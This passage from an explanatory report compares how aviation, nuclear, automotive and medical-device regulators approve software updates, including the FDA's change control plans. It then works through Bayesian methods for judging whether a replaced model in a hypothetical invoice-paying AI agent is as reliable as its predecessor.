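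The aviation, nuclear and rail schemes all require a fixed baseline, an analysis of what a change can affect, more work when the possible harm is greater, and some form of independent review. An organisation that runs AI agents could copy most of this fairly directly by recording the approved configuration, ranking agents by the damage they could do, and having people outside the engineering team review the important changes.

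The analysis of what a change can affect is much harder to copy. In conventional software, engineers can list every function that uses the height reading and leave the rest alone. They can't make such a list for a neural network, because its abilities are spread across billions of weights, and each weight may contribute to many unrelated answers. If a company trains its invoice agent's model further to handle foreign currencies, nobody can tell from the altered weights whether the agent will still recognise a duplicate domestic invoice. Even a change to the prompt can have unexpected effects, as the length limit in Claude Code did.

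If engineers can't rule out an effect on any function, "the areas affected by the change" means the whole system, and they have to test all of it again. Aviation regulators are heading roughly this way for machine learning. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers models that finish learning before they enter service and then stay fixed. Retraining a model changes the design, so the applicant needs new evidence about the training data, the learning process and the model's performance across its intended conditions. EASA proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise separates "learned" systems, which are fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and treats learning systems as the harder problem. Each retrained version of a learned system needs its own assurance.

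Tracing the effects of a change is imperfect in conventional software too. Engineers could follow every link between MCAS, its sensor and the stabiliser, but the analysis still missed how MCAS would behave when the sensor gave a bad reading and the crew was startled. Much of an agent is also conventional software, so engineers can usually trace the effects of a change to the code that connects the agent to the bank, even if they can't do this for a change to its model.

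They can also limit what the model is able to affect. The NRC lets plants count protections outside the digital equipment, such as mechanical stops on valves and limiters on pump speed, because these work whatever the software does. The invoice company could have the bank interface refuse any payment above $5,000, any payment after the first 20 each day, and any payment to an account that a person hasn't confirmed. If that code stayed the same, replacing the model could not put more than $100,000 a day at risk. The company would still have to test the new model to learn how many of those 20 payments it gets wrong.

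## Can a software update be approved before it is made?

Medical device regulators can approve a range of updates before the manufacturer has made any of them. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. It can then release any update that fits the description and passes the tests, without a new application. The invoice company could do something similar by deciding before Wednesday which new models it would accept and which tests each must pass before the clerk steps back. The method requires knowing roughly what will change, which is difficult when part of the product belongs to someone else.

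### Comparison with a device already on the market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices can go on sale. Many reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. It may work differently, as long as the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

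In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) treat substantial equivalence as an informal version of a not-worse claim, which is a stated degree of confidence that a new system fails no more often than the old one. The 510(k) route does not require that confidence to be stated as a number.

A manufacturer must normally apply for authorisation again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A model that improves with every batch of new data could therefore need an application for each retraining. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising medical AI, says that in practice manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation.

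### The parts of a change plan

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the 2025 edition keeps them. One of its hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses heart signals and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

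The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. For the monitor, the manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer must state whether people or software will install them, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also sets the test criteria in advance. The new monitor must give significantly fewer false alarms than the original version, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals.

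The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. One risk for the monitor is that a model trained to sound fewer alarms will also miss more emergencies, so the protocol measures both.

If the retrained monitor passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. In another version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer would have to submit a new application to advertise this ability, even though the model is no worse at its original job.

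| Hypothetical device | Update the plan allows | Update that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability in advance |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones with suitable cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
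| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Better detection and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example shows how strict the scheme is. The manufacturer makes a change that the plan allows, but it can't use the reference standard it promised, so it substitutes another. It then needs a new application, however good the results look. Otherwise, a manufacturer could wait until it had seen the model and then choose a test the model happens to pass.

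The FDA also limits how far a series of updates can drift. Another manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application. The American rule for nuclear plants has no such limit.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. Its maker, IMVARIA, later added a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The new version combines this model with the old one and uses the old one alone when any of the extra information is missing.

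*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions gave different answers for 10 patients. Since version 2 was right about six more patients, it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. Those two negative flips are 0.9% of version 1's 222 correct answers, a lower rate than in any of Sheng and Lu's comparisons of language models. Keeping the old model inside the new version probably helped.

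The plan required version 2 to be "non-inferior", meaning that any loss had to be smaller than a margin fixed in advance. If $d$ is the new version's score minus the old one's, and $\Delta$ is the margin, the test is

$$\text{lower confidence limit of } d > -\Delta$$

The margin was 10 percentage points. The lower limits of the intervals were −1.2 points for identifying IPF and −0.5 for ruling it out, so version 2 passed easily. Both intervals also included zero, so the results don't show that version 2 is better.

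Ten points is a wide margin. If tested on enough patients, a version that identified only 32% of IPF cases would still count as non-inferior to one that identified 41%, and it would exceed the plan's separate minimum of 30%. IMVARIA could defend this for software that gives a doctor one piece of evidence among several. For the invoice agent, the same margin would allow almost one wrong payment in ten.

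Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets an easier set of cases. But if IMVARIA reused these patients for many future versions, its engineers could end up selecting changes that suit those 300 people and not patients in general.

### How many manufacturers have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found that 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

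Part of the difference may come from how the researchers identified plans, since the public records are unreliable. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and device summaries were inconsistent for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans. The paper also reports 170 devices with plans by April 2026, apparently including devices without AI.

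The public descriptions are often incomplete. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found 72% of plans disclosed all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. The radiology review gave its 34 plans an average score of 5 on an eight-point scale. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining.

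The confidential plans that the FDA reviewed may contain more detail, but a hospital that relies on a device's record has only the public information and often can't tell from it how much the device may change. Both studies measured disclosure, so they don't show whether updates under these plans turned out well.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, but AI in many medical devices does. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

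Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A hospital system that retrains itself each month within documented limits could therefore keep its approval.

The size of this exemption is unclear because, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give about future changes. The paper describes the FDA's approach as the most developed one to follow. A provider might try to write "we will periodically improve the model", which would exempt almost any change, while an assessor might insist on named changes with pass marks.

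The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Europe's separate law on medical devices may also gain change plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that these plans would cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, which is often impossible for innovative AI.

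### Approving the process for updating cars

Under UN Regulation 156, which came into force in 2021, the approval authority audits a vehicle manufacturer's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Before each release, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles will receive the update and whether it affects any system the authority has approved, such as the brakes or steering. The manufacturer can release a new music player directly, but must go back to the authority first if an update would affect the approval of the braking system. It must also record which software versions each vehicle type uses, protect updates from tampering, and ensure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle on its previous version or in a safe state.

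The certificate is evidence that the manufacturer handles updates carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular update is safe. As in aviation and rail, much depends on the manufacturer classifying its own changes correctly.

### Miles driven on earlier software

The United States doesn't apply the UN regulation. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety agency, NHTSA, can require a recall if it finds a defect. States such as California also issue permits for driverless cars, but these mainly control where and under what conditions a company may operate. Developers can therefore release new driving software often and still count the miles driven by different versions toward a single total.

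Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, has published the best-known record of this kind. In a 2025 study, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Those miles were driven on many software releases, so the result is an average across them. This is good evidence that Waymo's process for developing and checking software had worked well up to then, but weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

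Critics such as Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that a software change can invalidate earlier road testing, so a developer can't simply add new miles to the old total. If every change restarts the count, it is almost impossible to prove safety through driving alone. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

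A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks would cover 8 million miles on each release. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, it would have a 92% chance of driving that far without a death, so a clean record on one release provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The fleet would need more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles on one release.

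Less serious crashes are common enough to count separately for each release. If human drivers in the area have 3 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 24 in 8 million miles. A fleet with 80% fewer would have about 5, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. A developer could therefore judge each release by its minor crashes and use the combined record across releases for rare, severe ones. This works only if releases with few minor crashes also tend to have few severe ones.

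Outsiders can't easily do this check. NHTSA's crash reports have a field for the software version, but companies can mark it as confidential, and they don't have to publish their mileage for each version.

A large total can also hide failures in an unusual situation. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. That December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because the vehicles could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem.

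### When the model belongs to someone else

Change plans have so far mostly covered models that device makers train themselves. MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI, most of which did not use generative AI. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports in *Predetermined change control plan* that the FDA cleared the first device with a language model that talks to patients, UpDoc, in December 2025. There is no well-documented case of a plan that lets a manufacturer replace one general-purpose language model with another.

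Such a plan would be hard to write because the manufacturer can't describe a change that another company hasn't announced. It could instead describe the change by the tests the new model must pass, for example "any newer version of this model that passes the following tests". But this wouldn't narrow down what might be different, so the tests would have to cover everything the device does. The FDA might also reject the description as too vague. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement".

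A silent update is a more basic problem, because a manufacturer can't test a change before release if it learns of the change afterwards. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a provider's update can alter a regulated product's behaviour without visibly changing the product's own code. Officially, the device would still be the version the FDA authorised.

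The FDA raised these problems in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no rules. Under the approach it discusses, the manufacturer would still be responsible for evaluating the finished device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). The agency also asks how manufacturers could detect an outside developer's updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that manufacturers may have little information about the outside model, including its version control.

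Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a suggestion in the FDA's paper that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files about their models. A device maker could then refer to a file without seeing the developer's secrets. This would help the FDA understand an update, but the device maker would still have to find out how the update affects its product.

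The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmark tests. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should set pass marks for devices whose answers vary. Using another language model to grade the answers wouldn't solve this problem. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating such a grader, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen using one.

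The EU AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs to comply. A large company that sells to hospitals might be able to negotiate advance notice of every model change, but a small one would probably have to accept the model supplier's standard terms.

Even a manufacturer that uses a fixed snapshot must switch models when the provider retires it. With Anthropic's minimum notice, it would have 60 days to run the whole protocol. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for restoring a device's previous version if an update goes wrong. IMVARIA could keep Fibresolve's old model as a fallback because it owns that model, but a manufacturer that rents a model can't return to it once the provider shuts it down. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would solve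 both problems, if the model is good enough for the job and the manufacturer can afford to maintain it.

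## How much can the old version's record count towards the new one?

There is no general figure. Statistical methods can count an old version's record towards the new one, but they must assume how much versions differ, and a single version's record contains no information about that. After 10,000 tasks without a failure on the old version, the new one may need anywhere from no tests to about 3,000, depending on the assumption.

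### Counting each old success as a fraction

The simplest method gives every old success a weight between 0 and 1. The method is Bayesian, so the company starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive. A uniform prior treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

If the pfd is $x$, the chance of $n_{\text{old}}$ successes in a row is $(1-x)^{n_{\text{old}}}$. Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 to raise this expression to a power $a$, the weight, which is why statisticians call the method a power prior. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, a weight of 0 ignores the old data and a weight of 1 treats them as if they came from the new system. After $n_{\text{new}}$ clean tasks with the new version, and starting from a uniform prior, the probability that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000 is

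$$1 - 0.999^{\,a\,n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}} + 1}$$

This reaches 95% when the weighted old successes and the new ones total 2,994, which is almost the number the rule of three gives.

| Weight | New clean tasks needed after 3,000 old ones | After 10,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,994 | 2,994 |
| 0.1 | 2,694 | 1,994 |
| 0.2 | 2,394 | 994 |
| 0.3 | 2,094 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 10,000 old tasks, a weight of 0.2 leaves about 1,000 tests to run and a weight of 0.3 leaves none. A company that chose 0.3 would need to justify choosing it over 0.2, and "the new model is quite similar" isn't precise enough to do that.

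### Can the results choose the weight?

Statisticians have the same problem when they want to reuse patient data from an earlier clinical trial. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) describes several ways of setting the weight given to the old data by how well it agrees with the new data. In the normalized power prior, for example, the weight has its own prior distribution, which the new results update.

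This helps very little when both records are clean. Suppose the company starts by treating all weights from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that the average is 0.5. After 10,000 clean tasks on the old version and 1,000 on the new one, the probability of each weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1 + 10{,}000a}{1 + 10{,}000a + 1{,}000}$$

The average weight rises only to 0.56, and further clean tests could never raise it above about two thirds, because a clean run is unsurprising under almost any weight. The probability of 1,000 clean tests is 67% if the weight given to the old record is 0.2 and 91% if it is 1, so seeing them hardly favours one weight over the other.

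*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) describes the same limitation for a different kind of measurement. In its example, the old and new datasets gave almost identical estimates, 0.16 and 0.15, with equal precision. The method still discounted the old dataset, even though it was pooling the two about as much as it can.

The method can also give the old record too little weight. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that the estimated weight shrinks to zero as data accumulate if the two sources differ at all. With enough tasks, the method would discard the old record even if one version failed on 1 task in 10,000 and the other on 1 in 11,000, a difference that would hardly matter to the company. Neelon and O'Malley likewise found in simulations that the method can discount large datasets more than its users want.

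### Learning from several past versions

A company that has already replaced its agent's model several times has better evidence, because it can see how much reliability differed between versions. A hierarchical statistical model treats each version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) as a draw from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the past versions, and uses it as the prior for the next version's pfd.

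Suppose a company has checked 10,000 tasks on each of five past versions and found 0, 0, 1, 2 and 17 failures. The average is 4 failures, or a pfd of 0.0004. If all five versions had the same pfd, chance alone would give the counts a variance of about 4. The actual variance is 53.5, so about 49.5 of it comes from real differences between versions. Converted from counts to pfds, that is a variance of $4.95 \times 10^{-7}$. If the pfds follow a beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown probability, the prior for the next version is worth roughly

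$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}} = \frac{0.0004}{4.95 \times 10^{-7}} \approx 800 \text{ tasks}$$

The 50,000 old tasks therefore count as about 800 new ones, a weight of 1.6%. Testing the old versions ten times as long would hardly increase that number, because differences between versions set the limit. Even so, the next version would need only about 640 clean tasks to support "below 1 in 1,000", since most of its predecessors were well below that level.

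Five versions give only a rough estimate of how much versions vary. Without the version that failed 17 times, the other four would differ barely more than chance predicts, and the company would conclude that it could count their records almost in full. A company that has not yet had a bad update would draw the same conclusion from its own records.

Littlewood and colleagues describe models of this kind, which specialists have advocated using for nuclear plants, and raise two objections. The assessor has to assign probabilities to every way the systems' reliabilities could be related, which is hard to do honestly. The past systems must also be similar enough to the new one, in design and in use. An agent's record across five updates within one family of models may be little evidence of how reliable it will be after a move to another provider.

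### What does a bad update look like?

The company could also directly estimate how likely a bad update is, for example by giving 90% probability to the new version being like the old one and 10% to it being bad. *From priors to performance* describes a similar method from clinical trials, the robust mixture prior, which combines a prior based on old data with a vague one. The new results then change how much weight each prior gets.

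Say that a version like the old one has a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a bad one has a pfd of $b$. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the new version is bad is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-b)^n}{0.1\,(1-b)^n + 0.9 \times 0.9999^n}$$

The company can claim "below 1 in 1,000" with 95% probability once this falls to 5%. How long that takes depends almost entirely on $b$.

| Pfd of a bad version | Clean tests needed |
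|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 76 |
| 1 in 500 | 393 |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | 830 |

In the first row, a bad version has a one in three chance of passing two tests, so passing both lowers the probability that the version is bad from 10% to 3.6%. In the fourth row, a bad version passes 99.8% of the time, and it takes nearly 400 tests for its success to look suspicious. The vague description of a bad update is less cautious than it seems, because the terrible versions it allows for are the easiest to detect.

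The published evidence doesn't settle which row applies. Qwen3 lost 2.6% of old successes in school mathematics. If a bad update made the invoice agent fail at that rate, 29 clean tests would be enough. But companies are least likely to notice and publish small regressions.

The number of tests needed also depends on the other two assumptions. If the probability of a bad update were 30% instead of 10%, it would rise from 393 to 1,103. And the invoice company can't claim a pfd of 1 in 10,000 for its old agent, because 3,000 clean invoices don't support a figure that low. If it bases its definition of "like the old version" on what those invoices do support, it needs about 790 tests to rule out a bad version that fails on 1 invoice in 500.

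After two clean tests, the company could correctly claim with more than 95% probability that the new version's pfd is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. But there would still be a 3.6% chance that the version is bad, and a bad version that has passed two tests has an average pfd of 25%. The new version's expected pfd, which is its average over all the possibilities, would therefore be about 9 in 1,000, nine times the limit. A company that cares about the total number of wrong payments should look at the expected pfd.

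### The not-worse claim

Littlewood and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't require a description of a bad update. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst result.

Their method needs two beliefs. One is about the old version, whose pfd is at most $p$ with probability $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha$ is the doubt about the old record. The other is the not-worse claim:

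$$P(\text{pfd}_{\text{new}} \le \text{pfd}_{\text{old}}) = c$$

In the worst case, the two doubts never overlap. Both beliefs are then true together with a probability of only $c - \alpha$. When they are both true, the new version's pfd is at most $p$. Otherwise it could be as high as 1. This gives an upper bound on the expected pfd before any testing:

$$(c-\alpha)\,p + \big(1-(c-\alpha)\big) = 1-(c-\alpha)(1-p)$$

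With $p = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $c = 0.9$, the bound is 0.111. An assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one task in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse, must still allow for failure on one task in nine. The bound falls quickly once the new version starts passing tests, because one pass rules out a version that fails on every task. The table compares the bound with the result from a uniform prior and no old record.

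| Clean tests of the new version | Bound with $c = 0.9$ | Bound with $c = 1$ | Uniform prior, no old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00135 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00010 |

The old record helps most at the start. After 10 tests it improves the estimate 16-fold, and after 1,000 it no longer helps. The comparison with a uniform prior is a little unfair to the conservative method, because that prior is an arbitrary choice and the conservative bound holds for any prior that fits the beliefs.

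The bound also never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new version passes. The assessor believes that the old pfd is at most 0.001 and that the new one is probably no higher. Both could still be exactly 0.001, so the worst case has to allow for that. If $\alpha$ is as large as $c$, the bound stays at 1 regardless of the number of tests passed.

An assessor can get below this floor by making a stronger claim about the old version. If the assessor gives a 50% probability that the old system has no faults, and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the bound falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 clean tests and 0.000037 after 10,000. Engineers can sometimes defend that probability of no faults for the simple software that shuts down a reactor, but it would be very hard to defend for a language model that reads invoices from thousands of suppliers.

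For the invoice company, the clerk's 3,000 clean payments and a uniform prior give $\alpha \approx 0.05$ at a limit of 1 in 1,000. With $c = 0.9$, the bound falls from 0.151 to 0.00106 after 1,000 clean invoices.

The company would still have to justify the 0.9. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on the claim that a new version is no worse than the old one, although many industries rely on that claim informally. They suggest that an assessor could use at least 0.5 for a bug fix, since programmers fix bugs more often than they make things worse. The figure could be much higher if engineers add an extra safety check and change nothing else. Replacing a component with a more reliable one is less sure to help than it seems, because the new component may meet its own specification and still not suit the rest of the system. A new model in a harness built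 for the old one could easily have this problem.

### Why the old version's distribution is too optimistic

Suppose an assessor is completely certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that it is still too optimistic to give the new version the same probabilities as the old one and then update them with the new test results, even though this seems cautious.

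Suppose the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) has a 90% chance of being 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10. The new version is the same in the good case but fails on only 1 task in 500 in the bad case, so it is never worse. It then passes 100 tests. An assessor who applied the old version's probabilities to it would almost rule out the bad case, because a system that fails on 1 task in 10 has practically no chance of passing 100 tests. But a system that fails on 1 task in 500 has an 82% chance of passing them, so the bad case still has a probability of 8.4%. Because the improvement made the fault harder to detect by testing, the assessor's estimate of the expected pfd is too low, at 1 in 10,000 instead of 2.6 in 10,000.

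The paper's worked figures show the same effect for an old system whose expected pfd is 999 in a million. The second column below gives the result of applying the ordinary Bayesian update to the old system's distribution, and the other two give the worst cases Littlewood and colleagues calculated. All figures are expected failures per million tasks.

| Clean tests | Old distribution as the prior | Worst case, improvement certain | Worst case, 90% confident |
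|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 8.9 | 26 | 114 |

After 1,000 tests the shortcut is only slightly optimistic, but after 100,000 it understates the worst case by a factor of three. The mistake therefore matters most for systems that need extremely low failure rates. For an agent with a target of 1 in 1,000, the last column matters more, because even a 10% doubt about the improvement raises the expected pfd by more than the choice between the other two methods does.

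### When more evidence about the old version stops helping

Salako and colleagues extended the method to claims such as "95% confidence that the pfd is below this limit" and found that a longer record for the old version can increase the amount of testing the new version needs.

The paper's example is a self-driving car that moves to a second city, but the same formula applies to a new version on the same roads. The company wants 95% confidence that the car causes a fatal accident no more than once in 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. It is 90% confident that the car meets a stricter engineering goal, one in 10 billion miles, both before and after the change. It is also 95% confident that the change makes the car no less safe. With these numbers, the formula gives the following requirements.

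| Miles without a fatality before the change | Miles without a fatality needed after it |
|---|---|
| Record ignored | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 30 billion | 314 million |

The old record reduces the requirement by more than three quarters in the middle of the table, but at 10 billion miles the company would do better to ignore it. If the company were only 80% confident in the change, less than its 90% confidence in the engineering goal, the old miles would never reduce the requirement.

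Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace the reversal to the 5% doubt about the change. Because the company hasn't said when the change might do harm, the worst-case prior puts the whole 5% on the most damaging scenario, in which the new car just misses the required limit if the old one was almost perfect. Billions of miles without a fatality are strong evidence that the old car was almost perfect, so they also make this scenario more likely. A car that only just met the engineering goal would have about a 37% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a fatality, while an almost perfect one would be nearly certain to.

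The small increase in the second row has a similar cause. The worst-case prior includes a 5% chance that the old car was hopeless and the new one is good. The old car's first successful mile rules out that possibility, which had counted in the company's favour.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience doesn't support such a pessimistic belief. They reply that none of the stated beliefs excludes it, so an assessor who finds it absurd should look for evidence that does. The 2022 paper supplies a stronger belief called unconditional improvement. Under this belief, the new version is no worse with probability $\phi$ whatever the old version's true pfd was. The reversal then disappears. As the old record grows, confidence in the new version rises steadily towards

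$$\frac{\phi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\phi\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n} + (1-\phi)(1-p)^{n}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the engineering goal, $p$ the required limit and $n$ the number of clean tests of the new version. With $\phi = 0.95$ and a long enough old record, the company would have its 95% confidence before the new car had driven a mile.

So the reversal is partly an artefact. It is hard to believe that good results from one version could reduce confidence in the next towards zero. But the old record may well stop helping, because if the two versions come from separate development processes, an exceptionally good old version was partly luck, and its successor is less likely to match it.

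Which of the two beliefs fits depends on the change. Unconditional improvement suits an addition that can only prevent failures, such as a rule in the bank interface that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts. The 2022 paper gives the similar example of a safety system with an added independent monitor. Replacing an agent's model is more like drawing a new product from a process that usually gives better results, so the weaker belief fits. Under that belief, the company can't assume that a longer record always counts for more.

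### Failures and clusters in the record

The calculations so far assume clean records. When a system fails a test, engineers normally fix the fault and restart the count from zero. In 1997 Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, a system needs 4,602 clean tests to support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 tasks. If one failure stays in the count, it needs 9,229 tests in total. Resetting an agent's record after every change can therefore favour the agent, because the reset also deletes its failures.

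Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, generalised the conservative method to records with any number of failures. The assessor divides the possible pfds into ranges and gives each range a probability, without saying how the probability is spread inside it. In one example, the ranges have the same probabilities as under a uniform prior, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Leaving the spread inside them unspecified makes the requirement for clean tests about ten times higher, raising it from 4,602 to 46,861. With one failure, the requirement rises from 9,229 tests to 52,320. Their solution covers a single system, and they refer to the earlier papers for two versions.

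All but one of these methods also assume that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. They gave a 5% probability to successes and failures coming in clusters and another 5% to their tending to alternate. The worst-case confidence first rose with the number of clean tests, much as it does in the ordinary calculation, but then fell towards zero as more clean tests were added.

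In the extreme form of clustering, the first result determines all the others. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) slightly above 1 in 10,000 then has an almost 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so a longer run without failures can't reveal the problem. Testers can address this by using invoices from so many different suppliers that an assessor can reasonably dismiss the extreme case.

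### Use with language models

No published work appears to apply the not-worse claim, or conservative Bayesian inference with two versions, to a language-model agent. The closest work borrows some of the ideas.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes using an older model's results as the prior for a newer model, a full-precision model's results for its quantised version, and a base model's results for a fine-tuned one. In a simulation with eight updated models, using the old results reduced the number of new trials needed to rank the models accurately. In some settings, though, the old results made the ranking less accurate than a uniform prior did, and the paper advises using such priors with care. Ranking models is also easier than supporting a claim that one of them fails less than once in 1,000 tasks.

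*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical statistical model called HIP-LLM. Like conservative Bayesian inference, it uses a set of priors, and it reports the range of results they produce. It shares evidence between related kinds of task, such as two sorts of Python programming, but treats each language model separately. In tests on four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated chance of success on the next task was between 80% and 87%. The estimates also depended on the mix of work. GPT-4o's expected reliability changed greatly with the share of each of two reading tests, because it answered about 91% of questions correctly on one and 55% on the other.

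The same hierarchical structure could treat successive versions of an agent as the related groups, like the models described above. Agents would still break HIP-LLM's requirement that every task start in a fresh session, and its developers say that agents whose results depend on memory or earlier tool use need a fundamentally different model. An invoice agent that starts each invoice with an empty context nearly meets this requirement, but one that keeps notes on suppliers' bank details doesn't.

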